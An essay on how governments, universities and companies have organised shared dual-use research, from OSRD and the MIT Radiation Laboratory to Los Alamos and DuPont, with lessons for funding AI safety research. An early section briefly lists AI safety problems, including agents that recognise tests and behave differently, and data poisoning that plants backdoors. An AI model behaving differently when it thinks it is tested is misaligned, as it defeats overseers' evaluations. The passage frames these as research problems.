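# How governments, universities and rival companies have organised shared research on dual-use technology, and what it offers AI safety

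## Why shared safety research needs an institution, and the terms it must settle

Dual-use technology has both civil and military uses, or produces results that can be used both to protect and to harm. Examples include radar, cryptography, semiconductors and artificial intelligence. Since 1940 governments, universities and companies have repeatedly pooled money, people and equipment for research on such technology, usually because none of them could do the work alone. Their agreements differ greatly in detail, but nearly all had to settle who would pay for the buildings and administration behind the research, who would own the inventions, and who could read the results.

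AI safety research now raises the same problem. The most capable general-purpose models belong to a few competing companies, known as frontier AI developers. Many of the researchers who could independently check those companies' claims work at universities, while governments hold the public money and can pass laws.

### What the research is, and who can do it

*Singapore Consensus* (2025) defines technical AI safety research as work that aims to make AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful. Song, Xue and colleagues revised this survey of research priorities after comments from a conference of more than 100 people. They divide the field into assessing risks, building systems that behave as specified, and monitoring systems after release so that people can step in. They exclude research on AI policy.

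Every developer faces some of the same questions in AI safety research. *AI Forge* (2026), a list of research problems from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, includes several good examples. One is how to explain what happens inside a model. Many current methods can show only that an internal feature correlates with an answer, but an auditor would want to know which mechanism caused the answer and how it will behave under stress. Another is how to test a capable AI agent (a system that plans and acts over many steps). The agent may learn that it is in a test, and its good behaviour there then predicts little about its behaviour in use. A third is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants a small number of doctored files in the vast amount of internet text on which a model trains. This creates a backdoor, a fault that appears only in particular circumstances. Nobody can inspect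 all that text, so researchers have to find ways to tolerate some bad data.

To study such things at full scale, a researcher needs a frontier model and a great deal of computing power, and companies have both. Industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI found no notable models from academia in 2024, and that the computing power used to train notable models doubles roughly every five months. Public supercomputers narrow the gap a little, but mostly for universities that were already strong. Between 2014 and 2023, about 71% of the users of America's shared national machines came from the top research tier of universities.

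Universities bring researchers who do not work for the company under study. Without enough computing power of their own, these researchers may be unable to reproduce or challenge a developer's claims. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) sensibly argues that the issue is whether they can check those claims without depending on the firms that made them. This requires less than unlimited computing for every professor. Universities also train new researchers, including most of those the companies later hire.

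Governments can fund work that earns nobody a profit, and they can compel companies to follow rules. The European Union's AI Act sets transparency and safety requirements for general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 sets transparency rules for developers' safety frameworks and incident reporting. Yet governments mostly cannot examine the systems they regulate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that policymakers still have little information about how developers test and monitor their systems.

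### Why a company spends too little on research its rivals can use

A company that pays for research bears the whole cost, but if its rivals can use the results, they get part of the benefit for nothing. Economists call this free-riding. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay. Even if none of them is careless or hostile, research that would be worth far more to all of them together than it costs may never happen.

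The classic account is *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow observed that research produces information, which costs very little to copy, so society gains most when everyone can use a finding for free. But then the finder earns nothing and has no financial reason to do the research. To earn money from a finding, a firm can patent it or keep it in-house, but to the extent that it succeeds, others make too little use of the finding. Arrow expected private firms to underinvest in research because it is risky, because its owner can capture only some of its value, and because a finding costs the same to produce whether one firm uses it or a hundred do. He expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, which is mainly used as an input to further research.

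He also noticed that buyers of information cannot tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have no need to buy it. Two AI developers who wanted to swap safety findings one at a time would face this problem immediately. A standing agreement avoids it, because the partners fix the terms before anyone knows the results of the research.

This applies only partly to AI, because developers do spend on safety where customers notice the difference. A model that invents facts is hard to sell to a bank, for example, so every developer has reason to work on the problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives this as an instance of competition pushing firms towards safety. It expects the opposite for rare catastrophes and exploratory research, where the costs come early, the benefits spill over to rivals and customers see no immediate improvement. Its evidence includes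 a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. That is suggestive, but researchers' preferences are weak evidence of what companies spend.

Some of the benefit of a developer's investment in safety also goes to its customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. The supplier may invest too little in safety because the downstream firms do not fully pay it for the benefit, while competition generally pushes those firms to spend more than would maximise the industry's profit. This result is theoretical, and the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had found no direct measurement of underinvestment. The report also noted an incentive to invest in safety, since a company that releases a dangerous product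 may lose its users' trust. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect a shortfall in exploratory safety research, but not an estimate of its size.

Rivals can most easily share pre-competitive research, whose results they can disclose without giving up what they compete on. Song and colleagues compare it to cooperation between Boeing and Airbus on aviation safety information and standards, and name risk thresholds, risk evaluations and some verification methods as candidates in AI. AI developers already share some safety information with one another.

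But the boundary is not fixed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a way of getting systems to do what people want, and it is now central to commercial products. A developer that shared the next such method might also be giving away a commercial advantage. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how a developer divides its chips between safety and capability, and finds that these side benefits for capability change how much the developer gives up under any rule that reserves a share for safety. Partners therefore have to draw the line project by project, and redraw it when a project turns out to be more useful than they expected.

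Arrow concluded that government, or some other body not governed by profit and loss, would have to finance research. But public money alone does not give university researchers access to the internals of a frontier model. A developer can provide that access and fund the work itself, but the researchers then depend on the firm whose product they are examining. The obvious remedy is an intermediary that takes money and computing time from several sources and works under terms that all the partners have accepted. Arrow similarly suggested a larger role for research institutes funded by industry, government and private philanthropy.

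### Overheads, patents and secrecy

Any such body has to divide three things, and the dullest of them causes a surprising share of the quarrels. Direct costs are those that belong to one project: a researcher's salary, a student's stipend, computing time bought for the experiment. Indirect costs, or overheads, are real costs that nobody can assign to a single project, such as the building, the electricity, the accountants and the staff who check that the work complies with the law. A funder usually pays them as a percentage of direct costs, the indirect-cost rate. Where the whole direct cost is the base for that percentage,

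total = direct costs × (1 + rate)

A project with direct costs of $400,000 at a university with a 50% overhead rate costs $600,000 in total. The $200,000 overhead is half of the direct costs but a third of the total, and in arguments about overheads, one side often quotes the first figure and the other side the second. If the funder will pay only a 15% rate, it provides $460,000. The university's overhead is still $200,000, so it has to find the missing $140,000 elsewhere or turn the project down.

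In practice, many agreements exclude some direct costs, such as large equipment, from the base used to calculate overhead. This matters for AI because a developer may well give computing time instead of cash. If the base excludes that gift, the university receives no overhead on it but must still pay for the security and paperwork it requires.

Holding title to a patent means owning the invention, while a licence gives permission to use it without owning it. A university might hold title to a method for detecting poisoned data and grant every developer a free licence, or one developer might hold title and charge its rivals. The value of title depends on which licences the owner has granted. An exclusive licence, which shuts out all other users, can be worth nearly as much as ownership, and an owner who has already licensed everyone for free has little left to sell.

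Agreements also separate intellectual property (IP) by its origin. Background IP is what a partner brings to the project, such as a developer's model and the code that trained it. Foreground IP is what the project creates, such as the detection method. If the new method works only on the developer's model, a university may own a result that it cannot use after the project ends, unless the agreement gives it continuing access to the background IP. The economist Richard Nelson argued in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"* that the results of basic research should be in the public domain, since nobody can predict which inventions they will make possible. He conceded that he had underestimated how often people would manage to patent them.

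Research may be publishable, controlled or classified. Publishable work may appear in a journal. The American government calls this sort of work fundamental research and leaves it unrestricted unless it classifies it. Controlled work is not classified, but its holders may not release it freely; the American term for such material is controlled unclassified information. Classified work is open only to people with a security clearance and a need to see it. Official documents are often marked with their status, as with DARPA's list of AI problems, which is marked as approved for public release without limit.

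Companies can also keep research secret without any government decision, through trade-secret law and the confidentiality agreements that their staff and partners sign. This commercial secrecy has grown in AI. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their largest systems. A project that the government would allow to be published in full can therefore still produce a paper that omits the facts another laboratory would need to repeat the work.

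### Grants, contracts and "university-led" research

Whether the money comes as a grant or a contract affects all of these terms. A grant supports work that the recipient wants to do and that serves a public purpose; the recipient owes the funder an honest effort and an account of the spending. A contract buys something for the funder, who specifies what it wants and can usually insist on getting it. Contracts suit research poorly because nobody can promise a discovery. Arrow observed that military research contracts paid the contractor's costs plus a fixed fee whatever came of the work, so the government in effect insured the contractor against failure. Charles Hitch, his colleague at the RAND Corporation, complained in a comment printed with Arrow's paper that aircraft companies, which had once built prototypes with their own money, now risked nothing, but he admitted that he had no practical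 alternative.

Sponsors like the term "university-led", but it is less precise than "grant" or "contract". It can mean that academics choose the problems, that a university hosts the laboratory, hires the staff and keeps the accounts while somebody else sets the agenda, or only that academics do the work. In the AI Forge programme, university teams are to propose and lead the projects, but the problems came out of a workshop that brought together eight frontier AI companies and officials from defence and intelligence agencies. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the money and management will come through a forum of universities, industry and government. Universities in this programme will therefore lead the research and share in setting its direction.

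### Seven questions for any arrangement

An agreement's title or its press release rarely makes clear how the partners have divided these things. The following questions do better.

- Who pays, and in what form? Cash, staff time and access to a model are not interchangeable.
- Who chooses the problems? A funder with a veto over projects has much of this power even if academics write the proposals.
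- Who does the work, and who employs them?
- Who bears the overheads, including any part that the funder's rate leaves unpaid?
- Who owns the results, and who may use them without owning them?
- Who may know the results, when, and who can delay publication?
- What stops one rival gaining at another's expense? A developer could contribute its second-best model, send junior staff to the meetings and still read everything that its competitors paid for. It could also use the meetings to find out what those competitors plan to release, which is one reason why competition law takes an interest.

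## The Office of Scientific Research and Development and the MIT Radiation Laboratory, 1940 to 1945

The United States government faced nearly all of these questions at once in the summer of 1940. Until then it had paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. Foundations and industry supported most academic science, and many academics preferred this because they feared public money would bring public control. By 1946 a new agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), had spent more than half a billion dollars on research, most of it at universities and companies. With little precedent to follow, it made up many of its terms as it went along, and later American agencies copied several of them.

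### A civilian agency that hired others

In June 1940, as German armies overran France, a small group of senior American scientists believed their country was badly short of modern weapons. Their leader, Vannevar Bush, was an engineer who had been vice-president of MIT and now ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research body. The group also included Karl Compton, the president of MIT; James Conant, the president of Harvard; and Frank Jewett, who headed both the National Academy of Sciences and Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. On 12 June Bush took President Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a National Defense Research Committee (NDRC). Roosevelt approved it, formally created the committee on 27 June and funded it from his discretionary budget.

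In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2022), the economists Gross and Sampat reconstruct how the committee and its successor worked. They rely partly on memoirs and histories by the people who ran the effort, and warn that some of these writers had their own aims for postwar science policy.

The committee had eight members: the four founders, the Caltech physicist Richard Tolman, one representative each from the Army and the Navy, and Conway Coe, the US Commissioner of Patents. Patents soon caused a serious quarrel with industry. At its first meeting, on 2 July, the committee made the radical decision to contract research out instead of doing it itself. Earlier plans for large-scale government support of research had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy while taxpayers wanted to know how their money was spent, and only the prospect of war forced a settlement.

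Bush took care to tell the heads of the armed services that his committee would supplement their laboratories, not replace them. The Naval Research Laboratory still regarded the committee as a competitor, and Bush had to win over other Navy offices to get around its opposition.

Within a year the NDRC had placed more than 200 contracts, but it had little means of turning research into equipment. It also had no responsibility for military medicine, although disease had killed more servicemen than battle in nearly every earlier American war. Roosevelt therefore created OSRD on 28 June 1941, with Bush as its director. It absorbed the NDRC, added a Committee on Medical Research and drew its money from Congress.

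At its peak the agency had about 1,500 people, only 850 of them full-time paid employees. Its spending rose from $6.2 million in the first year to $142.5 million in the third. By mid-1946 it had spent over $536 million across more than 2,500 contracts. Gross and Sampat put this spending at over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. It was a ten- to hundredfold increase over what the whole federal government had previously invested in research.

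### One project, from the idea to the renewal

Radar was the largest programme, and its history shows how a contract came about. The idea for a project could come from the armed services, an Allied government or one of the agency's own sections, which were small groups of civilian specialists who met officers working on the same problem. The NDRC already had a section studying microwaves, very short radio waves that promised more precise radar than existing sets. In the autumn of 1940 a British mission under Sir Henry Tizard showed the section the cavity magnetron, which made microwave radar practical because it could generate microwaves at useful power.

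A section normally drafted a short proposal with a plan of action, possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The full committee voted on proposals at weekly meetings, and Bush made the final decision. The review could take less than a week, and Bush could approve an urgent request on the spot. The committee had spent its first summer surveying universities' staff, equipment and current research so that it could find contractors quickly. People in the agency called the resulting list "the Bible". Sections favoured institutions that needed the fewest new people and buildings. They gave little weight to cost, and even less to spreading the work around the country.

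The NDRC chose MIT for radar because it had a few scientists who already knew microwaves, could attract more, and was close to both the sea and Boston's airport, where they could test equipment. Contractors almost always started work under a letter of intent, a short promise that a contract would follow, and sometimes waited months for the contract. The new laboratory at MIT opened on 10 November 1940, several months before the institute and the government had finished their contract.

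The contracts required the contractor only to study a stated problem and deliver a final report by a certain date. They set the objective in general terms and left the method to the researchers. The historian Daniel Fox, whom Gross and Sampat quote, called these agreements "part contract and part grant", since the government was buying research and not a specified product. To keep control of the work, the government used short contracts, typically about six months long, with an informal understanding that the committee would extend them if the work went well. Military liaison officers also followed each project. The short terms allowed the committee to drop a failing project without having to prove a breach of contract.

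The committee had little reason to stop the Radiation Laboratory's work. The laboratory began with about 20 scientists, and by January 1941 they were testing radar sets from the roofs of MIT buildings. In February the Army asked for experimental sets for its aircraft. The laboratory eventually employed about 4,000 people and supported research on more than 100 radar systems. By 1945 the armed services had bought over $3 billion worth of radar.

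Companies were involved from the beginning. Bell Labs, General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and Sperry Gyroscope supplied components and exchanged technical staff with the laboratory. The scientists had expected to hand a working model to a manufacturer and move on, but few companies knew how to build such equipment, and hundreds of subcontractors had to learn to make the parts. Manufacturers began sending engineers to MIT to study a device before producing it, and towards the end of the war those engineers often worked on a project from start to finish.

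In medical research, by contrast, laboratories sent in their own proposals, and more than thirty committees of outside specialists, organised by the National Research Council, gave each one a letter grade. The Committee on Medical Research usually followed their advice. Academics thus had more say in choosing problems in medicine than in radar, though Army and Navy medical officers took part in the reviews and Bush made the final decisions in both fields.

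### "No profit, no loss"

OSRD aimed to ensure that its contractors neither made nor lost money on their work. It paid their direct costs as they submitted vouchers. But a university would still lose money unless somebody also paid for the laboratories and administrators it lent to the war effort. *Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy* (Azoulay, Gross and Sampat, 2025) traces the modern American practice of paying overheads to this problem.

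In 1942 Bush settled on paying universities overheads equal to 50% of the salaries on a contract, and companies 100%. Companies got more because, unlike universities, they paid taxes. Jewett called the arrangement "more or less arbitrary but seemingly equitable", which is a fair description because taxes explain why the company rate was higher, but hardly why it was double.

The effect is easiest to see with an invented six-month contract that requires the same staff and equipment wherever the work takes place.

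| | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Equipment and supplies | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Overheads | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $40,000 | $50,000 |

The university's overheads are 33% of its total direct costs, and the company's are 67%. Overheads also depend on which costs the rate is applied to. If the university spent $10,000 on salaries and $20,000 on equipment instead, its direct costs would be the same but its overheads would fall to $5,000, even if the equipment needed a new building. If the committee renewed the original contract for another six months on the same terms, the university would receive another $40,000.

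Auditors then checked the largest contractors. If they found that the university had spent only $8,000 on overheads for the first contract, it would have to return $2,000. According to Azoulay and colleagues, 51% of large contractors had received too much and had to refund the government. The flat rates therefore gave these contractors a generous advance and postponed the argument about real costs until the work was under way, which is probably the right order in an emergency. Those costs still had to be settled, and no accounting standard yet separated direct from indirect costs. James Killian, later MIT's president, called the rate that would produce neither profit nor loss a "metaphysical concept". Some universities may have inflated their figures, and auditors pushed back.

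### The patent clause that companies refused

The NDRC's first contracts gave the committee sole power to decide whether to apply for a patent on an invention and who would own the patent. The principle was that the public should own what it had paid for, and several companies refused to sign.

Irvin Stewart, the agency's executive secretary, set out the companies' reasons in his 1948 administrative history. The government was asking them to move their best people from their own projects to the government's, at cost. Much of the work was close to what the companies already did, and relied on know-how they had spent years and a lot of their own money acquiring. Some inventions would be small adaptations of things they had invented before the war, and they might have made others later anyway. Yet under the clause, a company could lose the right to use such an invention in its own business while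 the government licensed it to a competitor.

Stewart was defending his own agency's compromise, but the objection is serious. The clause treated the foreground IP as if it did not depend on the valuable background IP that the companies brought to the work.

After long negotiations the NDRC wrote a second clause, and its length gave it the name "long form". It worked as follows.

1. The contractor reported every invention to the NDRC before the two sides settled the contract.
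2. The contractor had the first right to patent each one.
3. If it did so, the government received an irrevocable licence, free of royalties, to make and use the invention for military, naval and national defence purposes.
4. If it chose not to apply, the government could apply instead, and the contractor received a free, non-exclusive licence.

The NDRC wanted its licence to cover all government uses, including civilian ones, but did not get those terms. A company could therefore charge a civilian department for an invention that taxpayers had funded.

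OSRD kept the original clause, now called the "short form", for work where the government had supplied much of the equipment, staff and training. (Later American procurement rules used the same name for a clause with the opposite effect, under which the contractor kept title.) The short form was standard for the large university programmes, including radar at MIT, rockets at Caltech and submarine detection at Columbia. It also covered medicine, where many researchers disapproved of patenting. The early contracts for research on atomic fission had the long form, but once a bomb looked possible, Roosevelt told Bush to secure title for the government. Every contractor agreed to switch to the short form, in effect retroactively, and the Army took over the work in 1943 as part of the Manhattan Project.

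The short form, the clause that leading companies had refused, covered about 86% of the radar programme by value, 98% of the malaria programme, and all of the fission and penicillin programmes. The companies won their exception where they had the most to lose, but the clause still governed a large part of OSRD's spending because most of the money it covered went to universities working in laboratories that the government had built up. The laboratories at MIT and Caltech alone received more than a third of OSRD's research money.

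Deciding who owned an invention was also easier than deciding who had made it first. So many contractors and military laboratories were working on radar that several were likely to claim the same device. OSRD therefore ran a joint patent programme for radar, in which representatives met every month to disclose the inventions they meant to patent, resolve conflicts and agree how much each application should claim.

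### Rival drug companies

The government paid for radar research and would buy the resulting equipment. Drug companies, by contrast, already did their own research and expected to keep competing after the war, so OSRD had to persuade them to share what they knew with each other.

Several leading companies had begun trying to synthesise penicillin before OSRD approached them, and they did not need its money. The agency signed token contracts with them that carried no funding but were intended to help them exchange information and licences. Bush controlled decisions about patent applications. OSRD could also compel the participants to license their inventions to one another at reasonable royalties, and it obtained antitrust protection for companies that worked together.

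The research failed because the chemistry was harder than expected, the chemists had too little penicillin to test, and the British and American teams did not share enough information. OSRD closed the programme once other producers had learned to make natural penicillin in large quantities. The token contract is an interesting design, but it did not lead to success during the war. The work did help chemists develop useful semi-synthetic penicillins in the 1950s.

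Natural penicillin needed better production more than new science. The Committee on Medical Research brought together Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle, all of them reluctant, with a Department of Agriculture laboratory experienced in growing mould. The committee passed information between them and negotiated antitrust waivers, while the companies paid for their own work. The companies had little to dispute, because penicillin was a known molecule and only the processes for making it could be patented. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 to under $1. Sharing certainly helped, but so did the War Production Board, which found equipment and recruited 20 companies to expand production, and the two effects are hard to separate. Parallel research on synthetic penicillin may even have slowed the expansion, since companies allegedly hesitated to build plants that a synthetic drug could make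 worthless.

Malaria is the more instructive case for rivals with secrets. Researchers needed a substitute for quinine, and drug companies held thousands of compounds that might include one. The National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, sold no drugs and agreed to receive information about these compounds in confidence. The Committee on Medical Research set up categories of information so that a company could contribute a compound confidentially if it had a commercial interest in it. Many companies took part without signing a contract, perhaps because they disliked the short-form clause.

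William Mansfield Clark, who led the programme, wanted to protect the companies' interests. Bush and A. N. Richards, the pharmacologist who chaired the medical committee, wanted wider disclosure, and the two sides argued about it throughout the war. Still, the programme supported research on more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people, and its final survey covered compounds from over 100 companies and institutions. One result was chloroquine, which came too late to help during the war but became a major malaria drug afterwards. The armed forces relied on atabrine, an existing drug that the programme had shown to be safe and effective.

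### University leadership and secret research

Academics ran OSRD at every level. Lee DuBridge, a physicist from the University of Rochester, directed the Radiation Laboratory, and professors, students and recent graduates made up much of its staff. They had a great deal of freedom in how they worked but very little freedom to talk about it.

OSRD compartmentalised its secrets, telling each researcher only what the job required. Divisions working on related problems could share members, but they could exchange information only where the work required it. Even the Radiation Laboratory's name was chosen to keep outsiders from guessing that it worked on radar. When a group there began working on ways to jam enemy radar, OSRD soon moved the group to a separate laboratory at Harvard, partly because the work needed tighter security.

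People within a compartment talked freely. Physicists at MIT worked alongside military officers, engineers from competing manufacturers and a resident British liaison officer. This free exchange was one argument for a single large laboratory. The NDRC rejected a suggestion to divide the Radiation Laboratory's work among several universities, arguing that this would make the work less efficient and complicate security and coordination.

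OSRD's research produced over 10,000 technical reports but only about 2,500 scientific articles, mainly in medicine. The Patent Office also placed secrecy orders on most of the nuclear patent applications. Universities managed the research, but the government decided who could read the results. A physicist at the Radiation Laboratory could choose a method, lead a team and disagree with generals, and still have nothing to publish at the end of the year. Most academics accepted this as a wartime measure that they expected to end.

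Compartments also made an already complicated organisation harder to manage. Divisions fought over projects that crossed their boundaries, such as the use of radar to aim guns. They settled one such dispute with a joint venture, and Bush settled another by decree. Military liaison officers changed jobs so often that researchers had to keep explaining their work to newcomers. Gross and Sampat judge that the agency never fully solved this problem. In the field, military testers sometimes misused new equipment or drew the wrong conclusions from their tests, so OSRD eventually sent scientists with the equipment.

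### Where the money went

Sections chose the institutions that could start fastest, which were usually the ones that were already strong. MIT received $106.8 million, or 23% of all OSRD research money, and Caltech received 17%. The ten largest university contractors received 61.5%, while the ten largest corporate contractors received 12.5%. Western Electric, the largest corporate contractor, received about a seventh as much as MIT. Massachusetts alone accounted for almost a third of the NDRC's contracts by value.

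These figures make the money look more concentrated among scientists than it was, because MIT's share went mostly to the Radiation Laboratory, which hired from all over the country. Companies also earned far more from manufacturing the equipment than from research contracts. But a university without a big laboratory in 1940 had little chance of getting one from OSRD.

Bush and his colleagues had expected complaints and decided to put speed first. The most persistent critic was Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia. He objected that a few universities and large companies received most of the money, that many contractors kept patents on publicly funded inventions, and that small businesses, independent inventors and less famous universities had almost no part in the effort. He believed that this was unfair and had slowed the development of wartime technology.

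The record on radar gives little support to Kilgore's case about speed. The problem was hard to divide because a change to one component affected the others, and a single laboratory handled it well. His objection is stronger in fields where separate teams can work on separate pieces. The malaria programme, for example, spread its work across many universities and companies and gave them different tasks to avoid duplication.

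### The effect on American invention after the war

OSRD's contracts had effects that lasted for decades. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected the records of every OSRD contract and the resulting patents, and matched them with the full record of American patents. They studied clusters, each consisting of one technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT is. They measured how heavily the war effort had affected each cluster by the share of its 1940s patents that OSRD had funded, and tracked patenting in these clusters from 1930 to 1970.

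Before the war, clusters that later received a lot of OSRD money were growing no faster than the others, but afterwards they grew faster. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD funding, relative to where they had started. A doubling of OSRD's share was associated with about 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. Electronics patenting in Middlesex County rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell briefly when it ended, and by 1960 was ten times its pre-war level.

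The economists looked for an explanation for this growth, and the most likely one is agglomeration, the tendency of companies and skilled people to gather where there are already others like them. New companies appeared in these places, existing ones moved in, and employment in related industries grew. The new patents were not mainly follow-ups to wartime inventions, and they did not come mainly from the inventors and companies that OSRD had funded. Later government research money helped, but growth did not depend on it.

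Since companies were moving, some of the gain in one county may have been a loss to another. *Inventing the Endless Frontier* (Gross and Sampat, 2020), an earlier version of the study, partly addresses this by comparing American patenting with British and French patenting in each technology. In the quarter of technologies that OSRD had funded most heavily, American patenting grew over 50% more than British or French patenting between the pre-war years and 1970. The gap was smaller in technologies with less OSRD money, so war damage in Europe is unlikely to explain all of it. The paper also found that the gains came mostly in places that had patented heavily before 1940, so the war effort widened existing differences between regions.

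Because growth did not differ before the war, these results are fairly convincing evidence about money and concentration, but much weaker evidence about the contracts. Every heavily funded cluster received an enormous sum in a short time, and most of the largest sums came under similar terms, so the study cannot show whether a different patent clause or overhead rate would have led to more or less invention. Patents are also a poor measure of work whose main product is knowledge that everyone can use.

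### How far the war is a guide

Gross and Sampat are cautious about applying OSRD's methods elsewhere. In another paper, *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021), they argue that an emergency changes the economics that Arrow described. When delay is disastrous, spending too much on research does far less harm than spending too little, so it makes sense to pay several teams to try different approaches to the same problem. OSRD simultaneously backed five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb and later abandoned two, an approach that could look wasteful in peacetime.

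War also made people willing to cooperate. The United States conscripted more than 10 million men, and nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in uniform. But wartime patriotism only partly explains the cooperation, because OSRD's research already involved 78% of America's leading physicists and 52% of its leading chemists by October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor. Many of them had joined expecting the country to enter the war. Even with the war as an incentive, companies refused the first patent clause.

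Other advantages are harder to reproduce. Bush had direct access to the president and, in practice, almost no limit on his budget. His agency was new, so nobody had written rules for it. Its customers were the armed services, which could say what they needed and buy the result. For a problem such as climate change, companies would have to adopt much of the technology. Gross and Sampat also point out that OSRD had only hundreds of capable companies and dozens of universities to choose among, while the United States now has thousands of such companies and nearly 300 active research universities.

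OSRD mostly applied science that already existed. Physicists understood how radio waves reflect off a ship long before the Radiation Laboratory opened, and Conant thought basic research should be done before a crisis, not during it. This makes OSRD a weaker model for AI safety, where some of the basic questions are still open. In *Science, The Endless Frontier*, his 1945 report to the president, Vannevar Bush warned against carrying wartime methods into peacetime and proposed that the government support basic research under scientists' own direction.

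OSRD closed in 1947, and other agencies took over its remaining research. Two of the university laboratories it had funded, Caltech's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins, are still open.

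## Laboratories that universities run for the government

Most OSRD contracts paid a university to study one problem for a few months. But some laboratories became too large, secret or permanent to fit inside a university, and many of the scientists they needed did not want to work for the Army or a company. So the government financed and directed these laboratories itself and hired universities to manage them. The best known is Los Alamos in New Mexico, where physicists designed the first atomic bombs. The University of California began managing it in 1943.

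### The University of California at Los Alamos

By the time the University of California joined, the government had chosen the laboratory's site, much of its equipment and its director, the Berkeley physicist Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the Army, wanted the scientists in uniform. Several physicists he needed did not want to work in a military laboratory, and as civilians they were free to take other war work. A university contract was the compromise. Seidel (1992), in *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense*, suggests that the contract was an afterthought.

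In January 1943 OSRD offered the university $150,000 for seven months of "certain investigations" under Oppenheimer. Robert Underhill, who negotiated for the university's governing board, the Regents, learned only that the project would never have more than 250 people or cost more than $7.5 million a year. Nobody told him or the Regents what it was for. According to *History's Coils* (Pelfrey 2018), the university's president, Robert Sproul, once speculated in public that it might be a death ray. Only Oppenheimer and a few other professors knew enough to judge whether the university should be involved.

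Groves had authority over the whole project. An Army officer commanded the post and its guards, while Oppenheimer directed the research and answered to Groves. The university hired the civilian staff, kept the accounts and bought supplies. It placed many orders through an office in Los Angeles so that the purchases would not reveal what the laboratory was doing. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973) calls the university the "Operating Contractor" for the technical work, but no university official at Los Alamos had authority comparable to Oppenheimer's or the commander's.

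The scientists did win an important concession from Groves, who accepted free discussion inside the laboratory in return for fences, guards and a remote site. Many of them had worked on other war projects and thought that compartmentalising information slowed research. Groves also made Oppenheimer responsible for security policy, which kept military officers from controlling what the scientists told one another. Groves still planned to commission the staff as officers once the dangerous work began, and the physicist Robert Bacher submitted a resignation that would take effect on the day that happened. The Army eventually dropped the plan.

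The financial terms followed OSRD's principle of no profit and no loss. The university received a modest fixed payment for running its laboratories after the war. The Regents had worried about losing money on their other war contracts when their overhead rate fell from 50% to 30% in 1942. But an accounting study found that the university's overhead payments had exceeded its anticipated costs by $2.5 million. It could put half of the surplus towards pensions, and it returned the rest.

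The Manhattan District (1946), the Army organisation in charge of the project, generally used OSRD's short-form clause in its research contracts, which let the government decide who owned any inventions. Los Alamos was a research laboratory, so the university could expect to own very little of what its employees invented there.

### DuPont's one-dollar contract

Companies that developed equipment for the project could bargain for more rights to their inventions. Under one standard clause, the government took title to inventions, but the company kept at least the sole licence for uses outside the project. A company that had relied heavily on the government's knowledge was guaranteed only a non-exclusive licence for those uses. Dividing the rights by use avoided much of the earlier quarrel over title, and could suit a partner that cared about a commercial market the government did not need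 to control.

The chemical company DuPont, by contrast, refused all patent rights. In late 1942 Groves asked it to design, build and run the plants that would make plutonium. DuPont had no experience with nuclear reactors, was short of engineers and thought regular production by 1945 was unlikely. It agreed after Groves assured it that the president considered the work vital. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, the contract paid all costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar. Critics had called the company a merchant of death after the First World War, and its leaders wanted to avoid being accused of profiteering again.

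All patent rights went to the government, which in return protected DuPont against any losses or liabilities from the work. For its Hanford plant in Washington State, the company refused to be responsible for reporting inventions. The government's patent staff had to draft the applications. DuPont would not let its employees sign an application until a representative of the University of Chicago, whose physicists had done the reactor research, confirmed that the invention was not Chicago's. DuPont's other contracts with the project used the standard patent clauses.

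DuPont's contract is best known for its one-dollar fee, but the protection against liability was worth far more to the company. DuPont also insisted on complete control of the plutonium work, so the Chicago laboratory had to accept a subordinate role. The University of California gave up profit too, but it got little control in exchange.

DuPont also left when it had said it would. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement, and it withdrew the following year despite a plea from the Secretary of War. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over from the Army, asked DuPont to build new reactors in South Carolina. DuPont demanded full responsibility and a letter from President Truman confirming the work's importance to national security. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that DuPont again accepted one dollar and gave up all patents.

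### How a temporary contract became permanent

The University of California wanted to leave as well. Sproul said in 1946 that he would be very happy to be rid of "bomb making, plutonium, and New Mexico". Groves had appointed a new director for Los Alamos without consulting the university, and Underhill gave notice that the contract would end in June 1947. The AEC persuaded him to allow one more year.

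Then the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who ran the university's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, asked the AEC for $9.6 million to build a particle accelerator called the Bevatron. A rival laboratory, Brookhaven, wanted an accelerator too. Underhill told Sproul that the Regents might cooperate over Los Alamos if the AEC helped to finance the Bevatron. In January 1948 the AEC's general manager assured Sproul that the university would simply act as the commission's agent. The university continued to run Los Alamos, and the AEC funded the Bevatron. Nobody seems to have written the bargain into a contract, but Underhill's letters clearly link the two decisions.

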